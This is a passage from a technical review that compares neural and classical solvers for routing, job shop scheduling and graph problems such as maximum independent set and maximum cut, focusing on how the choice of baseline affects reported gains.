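To measure the effect of tuning, the researchers gave LKH and NeuroLKH the same training instances. They adjusted LKH's settings with a general-purpose tuning program, and this tuning took much less computing time than training the networks. They also ran EAX, a genetic algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, with its default settings. The test instances resembled the training instances.

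| Test instances | LKH, default | NeuroLKH | LKH, tuned | EAX, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 points, evenly scattered | 0.436% | 0.027% | 0.009% | 0.014% |
| 500 points, clustered | 4.278% | 1.808% | 0.035% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 points, evenly scattered | 0.362% | 0.042% | 0.173% | 0.018% |
| 1,000 points, clustered | 1.876% | 1.860% | 0.046% | 0.009% |

Compared with default LKH, NeuroLKH's network reduces the gap on all four sets, and tuning LKH reduces it further on three of them. Tuning's advantage is large on clustered instances, perhaps because the network changes only LKH's list of links, while tuning changes much more of its behaviour. NeuroLKH also took 5,095 seconds on the clustered set with 1,000 points, compared with 522 for tuned LKH and 632 for EAX.

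The fourth set is the exception, since NeuroLKH beat tuned LKH on 1,000 evenly scattered points. But EAX beat both without tuning, so a paper that left it out would have reported a gain for the network that disappears against a stronger baseline.

### Scoring quality over time

Thyssens, Falkner and colleagues (2023), in *Routing Arena*, built a benchmark for the capacitated vehicle routing problem that replaces total running time with a score for the whole search. At each moment the program compares the method's best route plan so far with that of a simple classical method:

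relative gap = (cost of method − best-known cost) / (cost of simple method − best-known cost)

The value is 1 until the method finds a plan that beats the simple one. The score is the average of this value over the time limit, so 0 is ideal and 1 means the method never beat the simple one. Suppose the best-known cost is 100 and the simple method's is 104. A solver that finds nothing better than the simple plan for the first tenth of the time and then holds a plan costing 101 scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325.

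The simple method starts with one route per customer, merges routes where that saves distance, then improves the plan with local search. Most test sets had a time limit of 2.4 seconds per customer, or four minutes for 100 customers, adjusted for the speed of each machine. The researchers retrained most of the neural solvers on instances like those in the tests, which removed a disadvantage these solvers often have. The averages in the table cover 19 test sets.

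| Method | Average gap | Average score | Gap on evenly scattered customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGS | 0.004% | 0.02 | 0.006% |
| FILO, a classical local search | 0.18% | 0.08 | 0.96% |
| LKH-3 | 0.58% | 0.19 | 1.14% |
| NeuroLKH | 0.67% | 0.23 | 1.09% |
| POMO with added local search | 3.62% | 0.73 | 1.58% |
| SGBS-EAS | 3.81% | 0.76 | 0.22% |
| Simple method | 4.18% | 0.97 | 4.09% |

HGS does better on both measures, so its good final plans are not the result of a slow search. Two more neural solvers had larger average gaps than the simple method. The hardware adjustment is approximate because Thyssens and colleagues had to use separate scales for GPUs and ordinary processors, but only a very large error could account for the difference between 0.004% and 3.6%.

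The last column shows how a result can depend on the choice of baseline. On evenly scattered customers, SGBS-EAS beats both LKH-3 and FILO, so a paper with LKH-3 as its only strong baseline could correctly report a saving of 0.9%. However, SGBS-EAS does 0.2% worse than HGS.

### Unfamiliar instances

Ba and colleagues took solvers already trained on evenly scattered points and tested them on established benchmark instances, many of which come from real maps, circuit boards and delivery areas. They used 228 instances of the travelling salesman problem and 110 of the capacitated vehicle routing problem, with up to 100,000 points. LKH-3 had a time limit of a third of a second per point. The table gives average gaps on the travelling salesman problem.

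| Method | Under 1,000 points | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LKH-3 | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.08% |
| DRHG, a network that rebuilds parts of a route | 0.10% | 1.46% | 4.46% |
| L2R, a network that builds a route once | 5.9% | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| BQ, the solver from *BQ-NCO* | 5.0% | 19.0% | 52.0% |
| Random insertion | 10.6% | 15.3% | 16.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 25.3% | 26.7% | 25.0% |

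The last two methods are simple rules. Nearest neighbour always goes to the closest unvisited point, and random insertion inserts points in random order, each where it lengthens the route least. On the largest instances, BQ did worse than both and produced a usable route for only four of the 50 instances. DRHG came close to LKH-3 on the small instances, but it took 770 seconds on average, while LKH-3 reached its best route in eight seconds.

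For vehicle routing with fewer than 1,000 customers, HGS had an average gap of 0.29%, and the best neural solver, which relied on classical local search, had 2.60%. On the six largest instances, SIL, a network that repeatedly rebuilds parts of its routes, beat HGS with a gap of 7.40% against 7.86%. AILS-II, the classical method designed for such sizes, had a gap of 1.58%. The network's gain is therefore 0.4% measured against HGS and −5.7% measured against AILS-II.

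Ba and colleagues tested the networks without several additions that improve results, including extra versions of the map and training on the test instance. They attribute the large gaps mainly to narrow training, and an experiment in *How Good Is Neural Combinatorial Optimization?* supports this explanation. On evenly scattered instances with 100 points, POMO's gap was 0.13% after training on similar instances, 0.92% after training on clustered ones and 0.24% after training on a mixture.

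L2R and nearest neighbour both build a route one stop at a time, but L2R's gap was between a quarter and a third the size of nearest neighbour's. A network can thus learn to do much better than a simple rule and still be far behind a specialist solver.

### Does a hybrid method need its network?

Hybrid methods come closest to the specialists, but part of their success is due to the classical solver inside them. A fair test compares the hybrid with the classical solver alone and with a version that replaces the network with a simpler method. *Neural Networks for Local Search and Crossover in Vehicle Routing: A Possible Overkill?* (2022) raised the question of whether such a method could replace GNN predictions inside HGS.

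Tuned LKH provides a version of this test for NeuroLKH, since it uses the same training instances without a network. It did better than NeuroLKH on three of the four larger sets. *How Good Is Neural Combinatorial Optimization?* also tested both methods on 30 unfamiliar benchmark instances of 1,000 to 10,000 points, drawn from maps, circuit designs and industrial problems. But here NeuroLKH found the optimum more often than tuned LKH when both had the same training set, because tuned LKH's settings had become too specific to the artificial training instances. EAX found the optimum most often, or tied for most often, on 22 of the 30.

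GFACS, by contrast, is a hybrid method that owes most of its solution quality to its classical part. A network scores the links between points, a search builds routes from the scores, and classical local search improves them. On the smaller benchmark instances of the travelling salesman problem, Ba and colleagues measured a gap of 0.72%. When they switched off local search in the final round and took the best route from that round, the gap was 31.6%, worse than the nearest-neighbour heuristic. They also cite SoftDist, a 2024 critique that questions whether such learned link scores help the search at all.

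### Where a neural gain survives

A network's speed should matter most under short time limits. Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers*, with limits of 0.7, 5 and 50 seconds per instance. To imitate a delivery company with regular customers, they gave each test set a fixed pool of between 200 and 10,000 locations and drew 100 of them for every instance. Four neural solvers were trained on instances from the same pool.

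On one of seven vehicle routing sets, with half of the customers in clusters and a pool of 10,000, some neural solvers beat HGS at every time limit. The largest saving was 4.2%, by SGBS-EAS after 50 seconds. This is hard to believe because it would mean that HGS was still at least 4.4% above the optimum, although its average gap in *Routing Arena* was below 0.03% on a varied set of instances of the same size. LKH-3 was within 0.6% of HGS on this set, so it would also have to be about that far above the optimum. A difference in how the programs handled the instances, for example in van capacity or rounding, could produce these results. Each solver ran only once. Exact solvers can handle 100 customers, so computing the true optima would show whether the saving is real.

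HGS won on the other six sets at all three time limits. At 0.7 seconds it was 1.4% to 2.2% ahead of the best of the four neural solvers. The best neural solver did beat LKH-3 at 0.7 seconds on five of the six sets, by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points, but at 5 and 50 seconds it won on only two. Neural solvers can therefore beat a good classical solver when the time limit is very short, though not the best one.

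The evidence that training on regular customers helps is weaker. Thyssens and colleagues also trained three of the solvers on the wider distribution from which each pool came. Training on the pool gave the smaller gap in 13 of 24 comparisons across both routing problems. A network clearly does worse when its training instances look very different from its task, but these results don't show that training on the exact same addresses helps much.

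The best case for a network is a large batch of small instances similar to those it was trained on. *How Good Is Neural Combinatorial Optimization?* tested this case on 10,000 travelling salesman instances, each with 100 evenly scattered points, and ran the classical solvers on 32 processor threads.

| Method | Average gap | Time for all 10,000 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMO, one version of the map | 0.365% | 13 s | 2.6 kJ |
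| LKH, stopped at the same quality | 0.365% | 263 s | 10.7 kJ |
| POMO, eight versions of the map | 0.128% | 88 s | 25.9 kJ |
| LKH, full run | 0.0044% | 314 s | 12.9 kJ |
| NeuroLKH | 0.0004% | 75 s | 9.8 kJ |
| EAX | 0.0000% | 598 s | 35.1 kJ |

At equal quality, POMO was 21 times as fast as LKH and used a quarter of the energy. With eight versions of the map, POMO was still faster than a full LKH run, but it used twice the energy and its optimality gap was 29 times as large. NeuroLKH beat LKH on quality, time and energy. LKH was not tuned for this test because its routes were already almost optimal, so it is unclear whether tuning would have made it as fast.

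These savings are in computing time, not distance, and matter most to users who need thousands of approximate answers at once. For example, a planner comparing many possible depot sites may need only a rough route length for each. Even then, the result may not hold for routing with van capacities, where in Afifi's test very short HGS runs used less energy than the network.

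## Scheduling comparisons with dispatching rules and constraint solvers

In scheduling, the weak baseline is usually a dispatching rule and the strong one a constraint solver. On standard test sets, common rules produce schedules roughly 10% to 30% worse than the best known, while CP-SAT's schedules are less than 5% worse with an hour per instance.

A small example shows how much the measured gain depends on the baseline. Two jobs pass through machine 1 and then machine 2. Job A takes 2 hours on the first machine and 1 on the second, and job B takes 3 and 6. A rule that runs the shorter job first starts with A, so B leaves machine 1 at hour 5 and machine 2 at hour 11. If B goes first, it leaves machine 2 at hour 9 and A finishes at hour 10. This is the shortest possible makespan, the time at which the last job ends. A learned scheduler that finds the 10-hour schedule beats the rule by 1/11,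 or about 9%, but only matches a constraint solver, which finds the same schedule.

### From job shop to graph

In *Learning to Dispatch for Job Shop Scheduling via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) trained a GNN to replace the dispatching rule. They represent the shop as a disjunctive graph, where each node is an operation, meaning one job's time on one machine. The operations in the example are A1, A2, B1 and B2. Arrows from A1 to A2 and from B1 to B2 fix the order within each job. Undirected links join operations that need the same machine, here A1 with B1 and A2 with B2. A schedule gives every link a direction, and its makespan is the length of the longest path through the graph. With B first on both machines, that path is B1, B2, A2, which takes 3 + 6 + 1 = 10 hours.

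The network builds the schedule one operation at a time:

1. The program lists the next operation of every unfinished job.
2. Each node gets two numbers. One records whether the operation already has a place in the schedule, and the other is the earliest time at which it could finish.
3. Several rounds of message passing update these numbers. To keep the graph small, it leaves out links that have no direction yet.
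4. The network scores each operation on the list, and the one with the highest score gets the earliest free slot on its machine.

For an operation without a place, the earliest finish ignores any wait for a machine:

earliest finish = earliest finish of the job's previous operation + processing time

The largest of these values is a lower bound on the makespan, and each step's reward is the bound before the step minus the bound after it. In the example, the bound starts at 9, the length of job B. If A goes first, B starts two hours late and the bound rises to 11, so the rewards add up to −2. If B goes first, the bound rises only when A has to wait for machine 2, and the total is −1. The rewards always add up to the starting bound minus the makespan, so the shortest schedule has the highest total reward.

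The network applies the same parameters to every node, so one trained on small shops can also schedule large ones. Zhang, Song and colleagues tested theirs on shops with up to 100 jobs and 20 machines and reported that it clearly outperformed existing dispatching rules.

NeurIPS accepted *Learning to Dispatch* (2020), but in the published reviews, two reviewers doubted that beating dispatching rules was significant for this problem. Another noted that the network was around 20% or more behind OR-Tools on most of the generated instances. The meta-reviewer wrote that the paper had not shown how the method trades solution quality against running time, which made it hard to judge the advance over existing techniques.

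### The Taillard and DMU instances

Later results cast doubt even on the gain of learned schedulers over dispatching rules. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) reports results for rules, learned schedulers and CP-SAT on two standard test sets. The table shows average gaps on the Taillard set, which has ten instances of each size.

| Jobs × machines | Most work remaining | Learning to Dispatch | GM, 512 samples | SI GD | ProRL | CP-SAT, 1 hour |
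|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 19.2% | 26.0% | 6.5% | 9.6% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| 20 × 15 | 23.4% | 30.0% | 8.8% | 9.9% | 11.4% | 0.2% |
| 20 × 20 | 21.8% | 31.6% | 9.0% | 11.1% | 11.3% | 0.7% |
| 30 × 15 | 23.9% | 33.0% | 10.6% | 9.5% | 11.3% | 2.1% |
| 30 × 20 | 25.2% | 33.6% | 12.7% | 13.8% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| 50 × 15 | 16.9% | 22.4% | 4.9% | 2.7% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| 50 × 20 | 18.0% | 26.5% | 7.6% | 6.7% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
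| 100 × 20 | 8.3% | 13.6% | 2.1% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

GM is a network that samples many complete schedules, and SI GD retrains its network as it samples. Hu and colleagues' method, ProRL, searches for a short program of if-else conditions that switches between five dispatching rules. It contains no neural network and spends about 22 minutes on each Taillard instance.

The 2020 network does worse than "most work remaining" at every size. The rule's figures are probably right, since Ariño Fernández (2025) obtained almost identical ones in *Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks*. The likely explanation is a difference in how the rules ran, which can be as small as one line of code and still turn a reasonable rule into a weak baseline. Ariño Fernández let a rule choose only operations that would not keep a machine idle. In the procedure of Zhang, Song and colleagues,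 a rule could choose any job's next operation, even one that could not start yet, and the machine might then stand idle while it waited.

Ariño Fernández also tested how much the graph contributes. His networks learned to imitate optimal schedules that a constraint solver had found for small instances. One network used no message passing and scored each operation only from that operation's features, such as the work remaining in its job. It still beat the 2020 network at every size, with gaps of 5% to 21%. One network with message passing had larger gaps than this at every size. Another, which learned how much weight to give each neighbour, had smaller gaps at every size except 15 × 15, and its gap on the largest instances was 2.4%, compared with 5.0% without message passing. Good features seem to account for much of the progress since 2020. However, he chose the best version of each network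 by its results on benchmark instances, so the reported gaps may be slightly too small.

CP-SAT beats every learned method in the table at seven of the eight sizes. It also beats them at every size on the DMU set, which has 20 to 50 jobs. Its gap there is 1.8% to 4.8%, compared with 9.3% to 15.8% for the best learned method at each size and 27% to 32% for "most work remaining".

The exception is the 100 × 20 size (100 jobs on 20 machines), where ProRL outperforms CP-SAT by 2.8%, SI GD by 2.1% and GM by 1.7%. With five jobs per machine, useful work is nearly always waiting, and even the simple rule has a gap of only 8%, while CP-SAT has to schedule 2,000 operations.

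This gain may not survive a new test. Hu and colleagues copied the best results from the 2020 paper and from *Deep Reinforcement Learning Guided Improvement Heuristic for Job Shop Scheduling* (2022), whose network improves a complete schedule by swapping pairs of operations, instead of running CP-SAT. A current version of the solver on a current processor would probably do better. The comparison also leaves out classical search methods such as tabu search. *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (2026) compares its method with tabu search and genetic algorithms on the Taillard set, but not with a constraint solver.

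Another comparison by Hu and colleagues suggests that switching between rules does not require a neural network. They trained a network to choose among the five rules that ProRL uses. Its gap was larger than ProRL's at every size in both sets, even though training it took about 77 minutes per Taillard instance. On the Taillard instances, it did little better than running all five rules and keeping the best schedule, which takes almost no time.

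Rihane, Dabah and AitZai (2025) conclude in *Learning-Based Approaches for Job Shop Scheduling Problems* that learned methods are still limited compared with established ones and often generalize poorly to large problems. The Taillard figures support the first conclusion but not really the second, because the learned methods come closest to the best-known schedules on the largest instances.

### Flexible job shops

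In a flexible job shop, an operation can run on any of several machines, so the scheduler has to choose the machine as well as the order. In *Mamba Meets Scheduling*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran OR-Tools themselves with a limit of 30 minutes per instance. They trained their network on artificial instances with ten jobs and five machines. The table shows the network's average gaps on six public test sets.

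| Test set | Best of four rules | Network, one schedule | Network, best of 100 schedules | OR-Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandimarte | 28.1% | 10.2% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Dauzere | 10.6% | 7.4% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| Barnes | 20.6% | 14.8% | 10.7% | −0.2% |
| Hurink edata | 18.6% | 15.6% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| Hurink rdata | 13.9% | 9.8% | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| Hurink vdata | 4.2% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The gap for Barnes is negative because OR-Tools improved on the older schedules used as the reference. The rules took less than half a second per instance, the network took 3 to 8 seconds for 100 schedules, and OR-Tools took 11 to 28 minutes on average. The network produced better schedules than the rules did, but not better ones than OR-Tools.

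On artificial instances, the network overtakes OR-Tools as the number of jobs grows. OR-Tools was 4% ahead with ten jobs and five machines, but the network was ahead by 3% with 20 jobs and ten machines and by 2.5% with 100 jobs. With 1,000 jobs, Cao and colleagues report that the network beat OR-Tools, which ran for an hour, by 41%. Their average makespans, 9,038 for the network and 10,284 for OR-Tools, put the lead at only 12%. The larger figure is almost certainly an error, because the same column lists a 33% lead for an older network whose average makespan was slightly longer than that of OR-Tools.

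Even the 12% overstates the surviving gain, because at this size the rule "shortest processing time first" is a stronger baseline than the solver. The rule reached 9,571 in 84 seconds, and the network saved 5.6% compared with it. With 10,000 jobs, OR-Tools ran out of memory, and the network saved 4.8% compared with the rule.

*Learning Flexible Job Shop Scheduling under Limited Buffers and Material Kitting Constraints* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses data from four real production lines that process steel plates. Workers sort the finished parts onto pallets. Each pallet holds only one type of part, and changing a pallet takes time. The researchers ran CP-SAT for up to 30 minutes on each batch of 20 plates. The table gives gaps relative to CP-SAT's schedules.

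| Production line | Best of five rules | Network, one schedule | Network, best of 100 schedules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28.5% | 15.7% | 10.2% |
| B | 19.3% | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| C | 0.5% | 0.2% | −0.04% |
| D | 16.0% | 8.2% | 3.2% |

The network needed five to seven seconds for 100 schedules. Its results on lines B and D are good for such a short time, but CP-SAT could not change the order in which plates reached the sorting stage, because a separate search had already fixed it. A solver free to choose that order might have found shorter schedules, in which case the true gaps are larger.

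The rules were also at a disadvantage because they were general-purpose, such as "most work remaining", whereas the network's training penalized pallet changes. A rule that grouped plates with similar parts would have been a fairer baseline. *SLAB* (2026), a study of factories that build prefabricated room modules, does include rules tailored to its problem. Four of its eight rules account for the time that modules have to wait between some operations. The study also ran CP-SAT on four processor cores. In one of its tests, "first in, first out" took 314.5 hours on average and "shortest processing time first" took 265.1. A new method that only matched the second rule would therefore show a 16% gain over the first.

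### Jobs that arrive at random

In all the comparisons above that report figures, the scheduler knows every job in advance. In dynamic scheduling, jobs arrive or machines fail while work is under way. A dispatching rule works as before, since it chooses only among the jobs present. A solver has to run again after each event, keeping the operations already started fixed and rescheduling the rest. Papers that compare a network only with dispatching rules leave out the rerun solver as a baseline.

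*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flexible Job Shop Scheduling with Random Job Arrivals* (Tang, Zakwan and colleagues, 2026) tests a network that chooses one of ten dispatching rules at each decision against a solver baseline and a rule baseline. The solver baseline reruns Gurobi for up to 60 seconds whenever a job arrives. The rule baseline runs all ten rules on each instance and keeps the shortest schedule, which makes it stronger than any single rule.

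Each shop had six machines. In the uniform shop, all processing times came from the same range. In the mixed shop, 15% of jobs were much longer than the rest, one machine was three times as fast as the others, and some operations could run on only one machine. The table gives average makespans and the network's gain over each baseline.

| Shop and number of jobs | Average time between arrivals | Gurobi, rerun | Network | Best rule in hindsight | Gain over best rule | Gain over Gurobi |
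|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20 | 5 | 307 | 338 | 378 | 10.6% | −10.1% |
| Uniform, 20 | 20 | 416 | 420 | 421 | 0.2% | −1.0% |
| Uniform, 40 | 5 | 560 | 595 | 619 | 3.9% | −6.3% |
| Uniform, 40 | 20 | 596 | 627 | 634 | 1.1% | −5.2% |
| Mixed, 20 | 5 | 1,642 | 1,478 | 1,499 | 1.4% | 10.0% |
| Mixed, 20 | 20 | 1,660 | 1,550 | 1,564 | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Mixed, 20 | 50 | 1,757 | 1,753 | 1,797 | 2.4% | 0.2% |

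In the uniform shop, a paper that used only dispatching rules as baselines could have reported a gain of up to 10.6%. Using solver reruns as the baseline turns that gain into a loss of about the same size. When jobs arrived 50 time units apart, all methods did almost equally well because most work was finished before the next job arrived.

In the mixed shop, the solver was the weaker baseline except when jobs arrived 50 time units apart. Each time it ran, it planned as if no more jobs would come, so it filled the fast machine with short jobs and had no room there when a long one arrived. The network's gain over the best rule was 1% to 2%, small compared with the variation between runs. But a factory can't know in advance which rule will be best. The network saved 3.5% to 4.3% compared with the best of the three fixed rules that Tang and colleagues list for this shop.

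A better solver baseline would allow for jobs that have not arrived yet. It could sample possible arrivals, much as the strongest method in Barati and Hu's inventory benchmark planned against many possible future demands, or it could keep some time free on the fast machine. CP-SAT might also find better schedules than Gurobi in 60 seconds, since its logical conditions suit problems where two jobs cannot use the same machine at once. The network also had the advantage of training on the same type of shop and the same arrival rate as in the test.

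There is less evidence on machine failures. Zhang, Song and colleagues suggested in 2020 that their graph could handle them by adding or removing nodes, but left this for later work. Neither Tang and colleagues nor the steel-plate study included failures.

### Does a factory need an answer in milliseconds?

Defenders of learned schedulers reply that a better schedule is useless if it comes too late. Tang and colleagues say that rescheduling with an optimizer typically takes too much computation for real-time use, although they recommend it for uniform shops where jobs arrive further apart than the solver's time limit. In their simulation, the shortest average gap between arrivals was five time units. A 60-second solver run fits easily within that gap if a unit is a minute, but if a unit is a second, about 12 new jobs arrive before the run ends.

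In the steel-plate data, whether CP-SAT or the network finishes a batch sooner can depend on whether the line has to wait for the solver. On line A, CP-SAT's schedule for 20 plates took 6,706 seconds to run and the network's took 7,393. If the line stood idle while the solver used its full half hour, the batch would finish after 8,506 seconds, more than 18 minutes later than with the network. But if the solver planned each batch while the previous one was running, the line would not have to wait, and the solver's schedule would be 9% shorter than the network's. The solver could also stop early, but the main tables in these studies give its result only at the end of the run.

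The network's best results on these lines also depend on knowing the whole batch in advance, because it builds 100 complete schedules and keeps the shortest. A factory with that much information can usually plan ahead with a solver as well. When decisions must be made one at a time, the network can build only one schedule. In that setting, it took about 14 milliseconds per operation on line A, compared with 6 for a dispatching rule.

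A time limit that short excludes the solver but not the dispatching rule, so the rule becomes the baseline to beat. On the four steel lines, the single-schedule network saved 10.0%, 8.5%, 0.3% and 6.7% compared with the best rule tested. Those savings might be smaller against a rule designed for pallets. Some schedulers do work at this speed, such as those that assign computing jobs in Google's data centers. But a factory whose operations last several minutes could use a rule to choose the next job immediately, then switch to the solver's plan a minute later.

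## Repeat tests of graph neural networks on graph problems

Researchers who propose a new method usually choose its baselines. In a repeat test, other researchers compare the published method with baselines that the original paper left out, or remove the neural network to see what it contributed. Several such tests cover two graph problems, maximum independent set and maximum cut.

### Two problems with very simple rules

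An independent set is a group of nodes with no links between them, and the problem is to find the largest one. For example, if each node is a possible delivery route and a link joins two routes that visit the same customer, an independent set is a set of routes that visits no customer twice. The maximum cut problem is to divide all the nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In a triangle, at most two of the three links can do so.

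Both problems suit a test of GNNs because the input is already a graph, and researchers can generate random graphs of any size and density. For independent sets there is also a baseline at each end of the scale. The weak one is a greedy rule that fits in one line:

take the node with the fewest links, delete it and its neighbours, and repeat until no nodes are left

If a hub is linked to five outer nodes, the rule starts with an outer node and ends with all five in its set. A rule that picks nodes at random might start with the hub and end with only the hub.

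The strong baseline is KaMIS, a free solver built for this problem. It combines greedy choices and local search with reductions, which shrink the graph without losing the best solution. For example, if a node has only one neighbour, some largest set contains that node, because the node can replace the neighbour in any largest set that contains the neighbour. The solver can therefore select the node, delete it and its neighbour, and continue on the smaller graph.

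### A claim and two objections

Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2021), in *Combinatorial Optimization with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks*, train a new GNN for every graph, so the training is itself the search for a solution. The network gives each node i a number p(i) between 0 and 1. For independent sets, training minimizes

loss = −(sum of p(i) over all nodes) + P × (sum of p(i) × p(j) over all links)

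The first term lowers the loss for each node included, and the second raises it when both ends of a link are included. With P = 2, two linked nodes contribute −2 + 2 = 0 if both are in the set and −1 if only one is, so dropping one lowers the loss. At the end, the program rounds each p(i) to 0 or 1 and removes any remaining conflicts. The same method applies to maximum cut with a different loss.

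According to the paper's summary, the method "performs on par or outperforms existing solvers" and handles millions of nodes. On random graphs, however, the researchers compared it with only one other algorithm for each problem, an approximation algorithm too slow for more than a few hundred nodes. For larger graphs, they compared their results with theoretical bounds. They also listed published results from stronger methods for seven standard maximum-cut graphs. On all seven, both tabu search and another local search had found larger cuts than the network, which fell 1.0% to 2.0% short of the best known cut.

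*Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* (Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi, 2022) tested the greedy rule on the same kinds of random graphs, in which every node has three links or every node has five. On the five-link graphs, the rule found sets 6% larger than the network's. On graphs with a million nodes, it was more than 10,000 times faster than the network. The paper also cites results for stronger classical methods, including simulated annealing, which makes random changes and accepts fewer harmful ones as it proceeds. The table shows how far each method's sets fall short of the expected optimum, an unproven value from a statistical physics calculation.

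| Method | Three links per node | Five links per node |
|---|---|---|
| Original GNN | 7.7% | 10.9% |
| Greedy rule | about 4% | about 6% |
| Simulated annealing | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Belief propagation, a classical message-passing method | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Boettcher (2022) found in *Inability of a graph neural network heuristic to outperform greedy algorithms* that, on maximum cut, the GNN was barely better than the simplest local search, which moves a node to the other group whenever that cuts more links. A slightly longer search, which sometimes also makes moves that do not help, was clearly better. Measured by improvement over a random division, the GNN was more than 15% short of the optimum and the longer search about 6%. As a share of the whole cut, the usual measure, the shortfalls would be about half as large, because a random division already cuts more than half as many links as the best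 one.

### The reply

Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023) replied that Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi had singled out an unrepresentative problem. They argued that greedy rules are expected to do well on sparse graphs, and that real networks have hubs and other structure that these random graphs lack. They also improved their method by switching to another type of GNN and raising P from 2 to 10. The new version matched the greedy rule on graphs with three links per node but remained slightly behind on graphs with five. In their reply to Boettcher (2023), they reported that the new GNN's cuts were about 4% larger than before and accepted that Boettcher's longer search was still about 2% better.

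The objection that the problems are unrepresentative does little to defend the original claim, because Schuetz and colleagues chose these random graphs themselves. But it does limit what the critics can conclude. They tested one simple two-layer network, while the title of Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi's comment refers to modern GNNs in general.

The argument about speed is more complicated. The figure of 10,000 compares a laptop run of the greedy rule with the GNN's published times, which included a slow check for conflicts. Schuetz and colleagues have since replaced that check, so the true factor is now smaller. They add that their running time grows as n^0.8, where n is the number of nodes, compared with n^1.15 for the greedy rule, so the network should eventually be faster. But suppose the rule is still 100 times faster at a million nodes. The network would catch up only when the graph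 had grown by a factor of

100^(1/(1.15 − 0.8)) ≈ 500,000

which means about 500 billion nodes. A growth rate of n^0.8 can't continue that far anyway, since merely reading the graph takes time proportional to n.

For harder problems, Schuetz and colleagues pointed to their results on graph colouring, where linked nodes must have different colours. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi later helped to build a benchmark that includes graph colouring. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many links per node each method can handle on very large random graphs. With five colours, solutions typically exist up to an average of 13.7 links per node. A version of the Schuetz network stops finding them at 11.4 or below, simulated annealing at about 12.6, and a focused local search at about 13.0. The differences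 are smaller with three colours. These graphs are sparse, so the benchmark doesn't test the claim by Schuetz and colleagues that their network does better on dense ones.

### Taking the network out

In *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization* (2022), Böther, Kißig and colleagues tested whether a highly cited hybrid method for finding independent sets needs its neural network. The method, which Li, Chen and Koltun published in 2018, uses a GNN to estimate each node's probability of belonging to the largest independent set. It adds nodes in order of probability until it reaches a conflict, then stores the partial solution and later continues from it. The network produces 32 different sets of probabilities, so the search branches into a tree. The method can also call the reductions and local search from KaMIS.

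Böther and colleagues rewrote the program and ran it on 500 graphs derived from hard logic puzzles, each with about 1,200 to 1,350 nodes. With the KaMIS routines switched on, the average set had 426.3 nodes with the network and 426.5 when random numbers replaced the network's output. The random version also used a better rule for choosing which partial solution to continue, so the network was not the only difference between the runs, but it is still hard to see what the network added. Without the KaMIS routines, the original program did not find a complete solution for any of the 500 graphs within 30 seconds, although the 2018 paper had reported an average of 426.

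The same study also found that the GNN improved the results of Learning What to Defer (LwD), a deep reinforcement learning method that selects several nodes at each step and postpones decisions on the rest. Replacing the GNN with random numbers made the solutions noticeably worse. On one set of 37 standard graphs, LwD found near-optimal solutions in 4 seconds on average, compared with 121 seconds for KaMIS.

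Nath and Kuhnle (2024), in *A Benchmark for Maximum Cut*, examined ECO-DQN, the method from *Exploratory Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*. ECO-DQN starts from a random division of the nodes into two groups and moves one node at a time between them. Its GNN receives seven numbers for each node. Tabu search also uses two of these: how much the cut would grow if the node moved, and how long ago the node last moved. Tabu search always makes the best available move, but it can't move the same node again for a fixed number of steps, which stops it from cycling through the same divisions.

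Nath and Kuhnle kept only these two numbers and replaced the GNN with linear regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results. This version matched or beat ECO-DQN on 12 of 16 groups of test graphs. It trailed by at most 0.4 percentage points of the best known cut and led by as much as 1.2 points. Plain tabu search, which has one parameter to tune, performed about as well as both.

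A GNN did help when it was combined with a weaker classical method. The simplest greedy method for maximum cut starts with an empty group and repeatedly adds the node that increases the cut most. On weighted graphs from physics, this method reached 78% of the best known cut, compared with 96% when a GNN chose the nodes and 100% for tabu search, which used no neural network.

ANYCSP, a GNN trained with DRL that can move any number of nodes at once, was the only learned method in the benchmark that consistently beat tabu search. Its gaps were at most 0.5% on 15 of the 16 groups, while tabu search's gaps reached 3.3%. This gain holds up against a reasonable classical baseline, but the classical methods were about ten times faster. Nath and Kuhnle also ran two annealing methods designed for maximum cut, and no learned method found larger cuts than they did.

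### KaMIS against newer methods

*Unrealized Expectations* (Wu, Zhao and Arora, 2026) reports the broadest of these tests for independent sets. It compares the greedy rule and KaMIS with four learned methods: LwD, LTFT, DIFUSCO and DiffUCO. LTFT adds one node at a time, while DIFUSCO and DiffUCO use diffusion models, which start from random values and refine them step by step into a complete solution. The paper also tests two GPU methods that do not learn from training graphs. One of them, iSCO, is a form of simulated annealing that tries many changes in parallel.

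The main test graphs were random, with 100 to 10,000 nodes and average degrees (links per node) of 10 to 3,000. For most settings, the researchers trained each network on 4,000 graphs of the same size and density as the test graphs, so distribution shift can't explain a poor result. The learned methods and the greedy rule could each keep the best of 20 solutions.

The limits on computing resources favoured the learned methods. KaMIS had one processor thread, 64 gigabytes of memory and up to 24 hours. The learned methods had 96 hours for training on an A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and DiffUCO could use four. Even so, no learned method could handle graphs with more than about 3,000 nodes within these limits, while KaMIS handled graphs with a million.

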